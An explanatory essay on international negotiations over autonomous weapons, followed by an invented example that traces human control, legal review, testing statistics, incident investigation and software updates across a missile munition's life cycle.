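Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. At the September preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Two armies could then both claim human control, one by keeping an operator connected to the weapon and the other by setting a timer on it.

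The United States made more technical objections. Its delegate told the group that several paragraphs misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. One of these paragraphs proposed a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The United States could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but thought existing prohibitions already covered the problem. It also wanted the text to say that people attack *by means of* these weapons, because a weapon is not a person and cannot attack anyone. This wording makes clear that the law's duties fall on people.

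Turkey joined the consensus only after stating several reservations. It said that the word "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent that it reflects that state's existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which sets out many of the rules on attacks. Turkey also rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Almost no one in Geneva was demanding such a requirement, and even Norway's proposal expressly excluded it.

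Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same law, arguing that if every country interprets the rules in its own way, the differences may undermine the law. It wanted the agreed text to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining issues. It also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

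China said much less. It welcomed the report and supported further rules for emerging technologies within the CCW, along with a new mandate that everyone could accept. This commits China to very little, because under a consensus rule it can reject any mandate it dislikes.

The ICRC regards controlling a weapon's effects as an existing duty, so it partly agrees with the governments that say the law already applies. Unlike them, it does not think existing law is enough. A general duty to limit effects does not specify which limits a commander should set, and the ICRC wants binding rules that do, including its proposed restrictions on types of target.

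The claim that existing law is sufficient is strongest where the law gives a clear answer, as it does for an attack aimed at civilians, and weaker on the points that divided the delegates in September. Singapore and Norway both accept humanitarian law, yet they disagreed about whether people must be able to act on a new judgement after launch. A commander is unlikely to find the answer by reading the law if governments with competent lawyers cannot agree on what it requires.

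### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference, where CCW members decide what to do next. The group had recommended that they endorse its text and settle the form of its future work by consensus.

Support for a treaty was growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55% of its 128 members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

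There were two proposals for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. His plan would have provided 30 days of negotiations over two years, the same number of formal days that the expert group had used over three.

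The conference adopted neither proposal in full. On 21 November it gave the group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding, Jurist reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law governs these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent whose resistance weakened the agreement.

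The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC had urged governments in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

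Both reactions are reasonable. The group's previous task was to formulate elements for an instrument, and it may now draft one. But negotiators usually choose their words according to whether those words will bind them. A government might accept a strict rule on deactivation in a voluntary code and reject the same rule in a treaty. Until the legal form is settled, each delegation has to bargain without knowing whether its concessions will be binding.

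Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side during the conference. Its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes them all as supporters in its title, while Jurist describes them as supporting or being open to negotiating binding rules. The count is good evidence that many governments want more than voluntary norms, but not that they agree on what binding rules should require. Under the consensus rule, a single member can still block a treaty.

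The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as most countries did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines after the convention's own rules on mines had disappointed them. That treaty led many armies to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything these three would accept within the CCW, but it would probably not bind the countries best able to build such weapons.

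## Keeping control over a weapon's whole life

An operator can stop a munition in flight only if someone paid years earlier for a communications link to it. Test results also stop being a reliable guide to how the munition will behave once someone changes its software. A toolkit from AutoPractices, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, therefore covers a weapon's whole life, from before development begins to the decision to "review, reuse, and/or retire" it.

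An invented example shows what people have to do over a weapon's life. An army wants a small aircraft that carries a warhead, can circle for 40 minutes and can find lorry-mounted missile launchers. It will be a supervised autonomous weapon, because once activated it will select and attack launchers by itself while an operator watches its video and can call off an attack.

### Writing the specification

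Before asking for bids, procurement officials should ask whether the army needs the autonomy. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) want governments to examine why they are buying an AI system and whether something without AI would do. Here, a munition that attacks only launchers an operator has picked might do nearly as well. Suppose the army decides this munition would be too slow, because each operator has to supervise three of them and launchers hide within minutes of firing.

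The officials then have to turn the army's wishes into requirements. "The operator shall retain meaningful control" is useless in a contract, because no test could show that the supplier had failed to provide it. Goussac and Boulanin recommend requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable", including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. For this munition, the officials write:

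- *Direction*: the munition will not launch until somebody has entered a search area of at most 20 square kilometres and a finishing time, and it cannot change either.
- *Monitoring*: the operator sees the object that the munition is about to attack for at least 20 seconds before it dives.
- *Control*: the operator can abort until three seconds before impact. If the link fails, the munition breaks off, flies to an empty spot chosen before launch and destroys itself.

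If a user cannot monitor and switch off an autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants the weapon to have both a backup that deactivates it and a self-destruct mechanism. Jamming could prevent the user from monitoring and switching off this munition, so the officials ask for both.

The contract must also give the army the supplier's test data, access to the munition's logs and the right to run its own tests. The company that trained the software knows most about its weaknesses and has little reason to disclose them. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, warn that trade secrets and fear of liability may keep such information from the government. The officials file the requirements with a written reason for each number, so that anyone who later wants to reduce the 20 seconds can find out why they were required.

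All this takes time, and governments are trying to buy faster. Britain has set limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online catalogue of over 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin write that these products reportedly undergo a legal and ethical review, but little is public about how it works. Buying from a catalogue gets weapons to the front quickly, but units can choose only among the abort links that manufacturers already included.

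### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 figure cited by Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States is not a party but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

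Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They need not foresee every misuse because, as the ICRC points out, people can misuse almost any weapon. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) recommends involving military, health and environmental experts as well as lawyers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), a government that buys a weapon from abroad still has a duty to review it, even if the seller's government has already done so.

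This munition might be lawful over farmland and unlawful over a town, so a finding of "lawful" alone would be of little use. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviewers of military AI should identify the conditions under which forces can use it lawfully. The army's lawyers approve the munition for use against missile launchers in open country, provided the link is working at launch and the area has been checked for civilians within the previous hour. Programmers can build some of these conditions into the planning software, for example by making it reject any search area that includes a town. The lawyers' signed opinion names the software version and the tests they relied on.

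The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by the same two lawyers, adds that a finding that a weapon is unlawful should override any advice to use it. If the weapon is found lawful, a minister may still reject it on ethical or practical grounds.

### What 300 clean trials prove

The testers most need to know how often the munition mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher. On a test range, it flies past 300 lorries shaped like launchers and makes no mistakes. The testers would be wrong to report an error rate of zero.

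If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers therefore cannot exclude an error rate of almost 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*:

upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

The three comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. The testers would need 3,000 trials without a mistake to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

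The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers drove the same ten lorries past the munition 30 times each on one dry morning, they learned much less than they would have from 300 independent trials.

They also cannot test every setting. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five enemy tricks make 300 combinations. If the system passes one trial of each, the upper bound on its failure rate in any single combination is still 95%. Lowering that bound to 1% for every combination would take 90,000 trials, and the tests would still miss conditions nobody had thought of. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but this is hard with machine learning. Goussac and Boulanin explain that testers therefore rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture.

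A change of setting invalidates even the 1% bound. Suppose the software misidentifies 0.1% of ordinary lorries but 20% of lorries carrying long pipes, and none of the 300 test lorries carried pipes. In a farming district where one lorry in ten does, the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

This is more than twice the upper bound. The testers calculated the bound correctly, but it applied only to lorries like the ones they had tested. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, calls the combination of uncertainty about the software and about its surroundings "a toxic mix".

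Good testers reduce the problem by deliberately varying the conditions and having a separate team try to fool the munition. The testers should be independent of the supplier. In November 2025 Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena", developed with the company Advai, to evaluate models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks. The most useful part of a test report for a commander is the list of conditions covered, because the munition is untested in any others.

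### Designing the screen and training the crew

Testing the munition alone does not show whether anyone can supervise it. In another trial, 20 operators each watch three simulated munitions near the end of a six-hour shift. In some runs, a child walks up to the target. Half the operators abort within 11 seconds, but two take longer than the 20 seconds the specification allows.

The designers respond by making the munition circle once before it dives, which gives operators 45 seconds instead of 20. Some launchers will escape in the extra time. The change is easy to make at this stage, but might be impossible once the army has bought 400 munitions. The designers also remove a box that asked operators to confirm an abort, and make the screen show how long ago the area was last checked for civilians. They keep recordings of the trial because anyone who redesigns the screen will need the old reaction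 times for comparison.

Crews then train on the finished display. They need to know which objects the software confuses, but nobody had taught this to the Patriot crews of 2003. Instructors freeze the video, jam the link and insert false targets without warning. They record how many faults each operator misses and how many valid attacks each one aborts, because counting only missed faults would give a perfect score to an operator who aborted every attack.

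Commanders and lawyers also need practice, and *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) offers material for it. UNIDIR published the compendium in June, after announcing a similar catalogue as its *Field Manual* (2026). The compendium's scenarios involve autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. Governments can use them to train legal advisers, examine technical requirements, support legal reviews and stress-test rules of engagement.

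The compendium deliberately gives no legal answers, and facilitators can vary the operational details. The army's instructors could move a launcher from open country to the edge of a village, then ask a commander, a lawyer and an operator separately whether they would launch the munition. If the answers differ, the army's rules for using it are probably unclear. However, the disagreement may predate the munition. Earlier UNIDIR research found that many disagreements about how the law applies to autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law itself.

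### Authorising a mission and counting near misses

After reading the test reports and the legal opinion, a senior official authorises the army to field the munition. A commander then authorises each mission, which mostly means checking whether that day's conditions match those the testers and lawyers assumed.

In the ICRC's view, a self-destruct mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The law may require the commander to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene. The mission record should include the purpose, the settings, the software version, the time of the last check for civilians and the name of whoever approved the launch.

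Aborted attacks are useful evidence, which an army would miss if it recorded only its strikes. Suppose that in its first months the munition passes 100 civilian lorries of similar shape and wrongly selects four, and the operators abort all four attacks, so nobody is hurt. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of four or more mistakes would be only about 2%. The district is probably different from the test range, and the army should stop flying the munition there until it knows why.

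### Investigating a strike on the wrong lorry

In the invented case, the operators log the four aborts, but nobody outside their unit reads the log. A month later the munition destroys a farm lorry carrying pipes and kills the driver.

Investigators from outside both the unit and the company take over. They first ground all 400 munitions that run the same software, because they all share this fault, whereas one gunner's mistake is weak evidence about other gunners. They then copy the logs before anyone can overwrite them, and reconstruct what the sensor detected, what the operator saw and who chose each setting.

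They can also replay the same moment with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human gunner. The software no longer selects the lorry when they remove the pipes from the recorded images, but it still does when they change the light or the background instead. This is strong evidence that the pipes caused the error.

The operator had 45 seconds to abort but was dealing with another munition whose link had failed. Recording the cause as "operator error" would be accurate but would not prevent another death. The investigators recommend retraining the software, giving each operator two munitions instead of three, and sending every abort report to the testers. They keep the data so that a prosecutor or a second team can check their findings.

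### When an update needs a new review

The company retrains the software to recognise pipes. The army's munition looks the same, but the new version has not passed the original tests. The 300 clean trials were run on the old version, and retraining can change how the software responds to objects other than pipes.

The ICRC says states must repeat the legal review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, and it applies this to any change in how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. The U.S. Army's rule seems narrower. A modification invalidates the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, requires a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that do not change the operational effects.

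| Change to the munition | What happens to the earlier tests | Is a new legal review needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security fix for the radio | The link and the abort command need retesting | Probably not |
| New layout for the operator's screen | The reaction times no longer hold | Unclear under all three rules |
| Retraining to recognise pipes | The error rate no longer holds | Yes for the ICRC, arguable under the U.S. Army rule |
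| Battery that doubles the search to 80 minutes | The error rate per lorry may hold, but the munition will meet more lorries | Probably, because its likely effects change |
| A new type of target | There is no evidence about the new target | Yes |

Lawyers may never hear about a new operator screen, because it does not change how the munition selects a target. But if the screen adds ten seconds to the time an operator needs to notice a child, it weakens monitoring as much as a worse camera would.

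A change in enemy tactics can make it urgent to update a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two American military lawyers, describes an exercise in which the enemy put tyres on tanks and friendly sensors stopped recognising the tanks. Forces may need to counter such tricks within hours, but American legal reviews go through a central office. The article proposes that lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, that regional headquarters review changes to a system already approved centrally, and that a central board fast-track critical cases.

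Local lawyers would be quicker, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or be able to reach experts who do. For example, software that has learned from the tyre update to accept vehicles covered in tyres as targets may also accept a farm trailer carrying tyres to a dump. A lawyer who knows only that the update restores the weapon's original purpose would have no reason to ask about trailers.

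The second proposal could work if headquarters decided in advance which changes a unit may make and which tests the new version must pass. Those tests should include harmless objects that resemble the new target. Until the update had been fully reviewed, the unit could use it only where there are no civilians. This problem already arises in Ukraine, where the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in April 2026 to discuss how to review weapons that many groups develop and modify, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

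A munition that kept learning after launch would be even harder to review, because reviewers would have no finished version to examine. After a week, two munitions from the same crate might respond differently to the same lorry. The ICRC considers that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning changes in opaque ways after activation. The army can avoid this by letting its munitions collect data but not learn from it. Engineers then retrain the software at base, test it, give it a version number and keep the old version in case the new one is worse. If an army insists that its munitions learn in flight, its reviewers should specify beforehand what may change, because learning to fly better in strong wind is much less dangerous than learning what counts as a launcher.

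### Retirement

When the army replaces the munition after 12 years, it has 60 left. Technicians destroy the warheads and cancel the codes that authorise a launch. If the army sells the munitions instead, the buyer needs its own legal review, and the first army's tests on farmland may show little about how the munitions would perform in the buyer's cities. If engineers reuse the software in the next weapon, that weapon also needs its own legal review, and earlier tests may show little about how it would perform, since a different camera can change what the software recognises.

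Some munitions will have landed without exploding. The army's records of where it lost contact with each one can help clearance teams find them. The army should keep its other logs too, because courts sometimes try war crimes decades after they were committed.

### Control spread over many people

Several people shared control of this munition. Officials paid for the abort link, designers gave the operator 45 seconds, lawyers ruled out its use in towns, a commander chose the search area and an operator watched the video. Most of these decisions could not have been made later. Goussac and Boulanin argue that decisions made during procurement often determine whether a force can use a weapon responsibly. On this view, someone who looks only at the operator's last few seconds misses most of the human control over the weapon.

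The obvious objection is that when everyone has some control, everyone can blame somebody else. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes accountability for autonomous weapons as murky because it is "spread across an array of programmers, commanders, and manufacturers". After the strike on the farm lorry, everyone involved can truthfully defend themselves. The company can answer that its test report never mentioned pipes, and the procurement officials can answer that they passed that report on. The commander can say that they stayed within the 20 square kilometres, and the operator can say that they had two other munitions to watch.

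There is a worse version of the problem, in which nobody even makes the decision that matters. Suppose the army first planned for 0.5 similar civilian lorries per square kilometre, a search area of 10 square kilometres and an error rate of 0.5%. Multiplying these gives the expected number of wrong matches per mission:

0.5 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.025

That is one wrong match in 40 missions. An intelligence officer then accepts a district with twice as many lorries, a planner doubles the area, and an engineer lets the error rate double to 1% so that the software misses fewer launchers. Each of them approved only a doubling, but together the changes raise the risk eightfold, to 0.2 wrong matches per mission, or one in five missions.

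One remedy is to name who makes each of these decisions and give that person the authority to refuse. Goussac and Boulanin want clear lines of responsibility in procurement, and each command in the British defence ministry has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that the command has suitable processes. But naming people for the separate decisions would not have prevented the eightfold increase. Somebody also has to be responsible for the combined risk, and the others have to tell that person whenever they change a number. This comes close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

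Logs help investigators establish who changed what and when, provided someone outside the unit and the company holds a copy. But a log may show only that an officer clicked "approve", so the system should prompt the officer for a brief reason and display the figures they relied on. A named officer who lacks the time or knowledge to judge those figures would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they couldn't properly assess.

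International rules currently require little of this. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged that provisions on a weapon's life cycle carry as much weight as the rest of the Geneva text, but the negotiators later cut the references to design and development. An army can still adopt these measures itself. If its procedures require one officer to sign for the figure of 0.2 before a launch, that officer can refuse or ask for a smaller search area.
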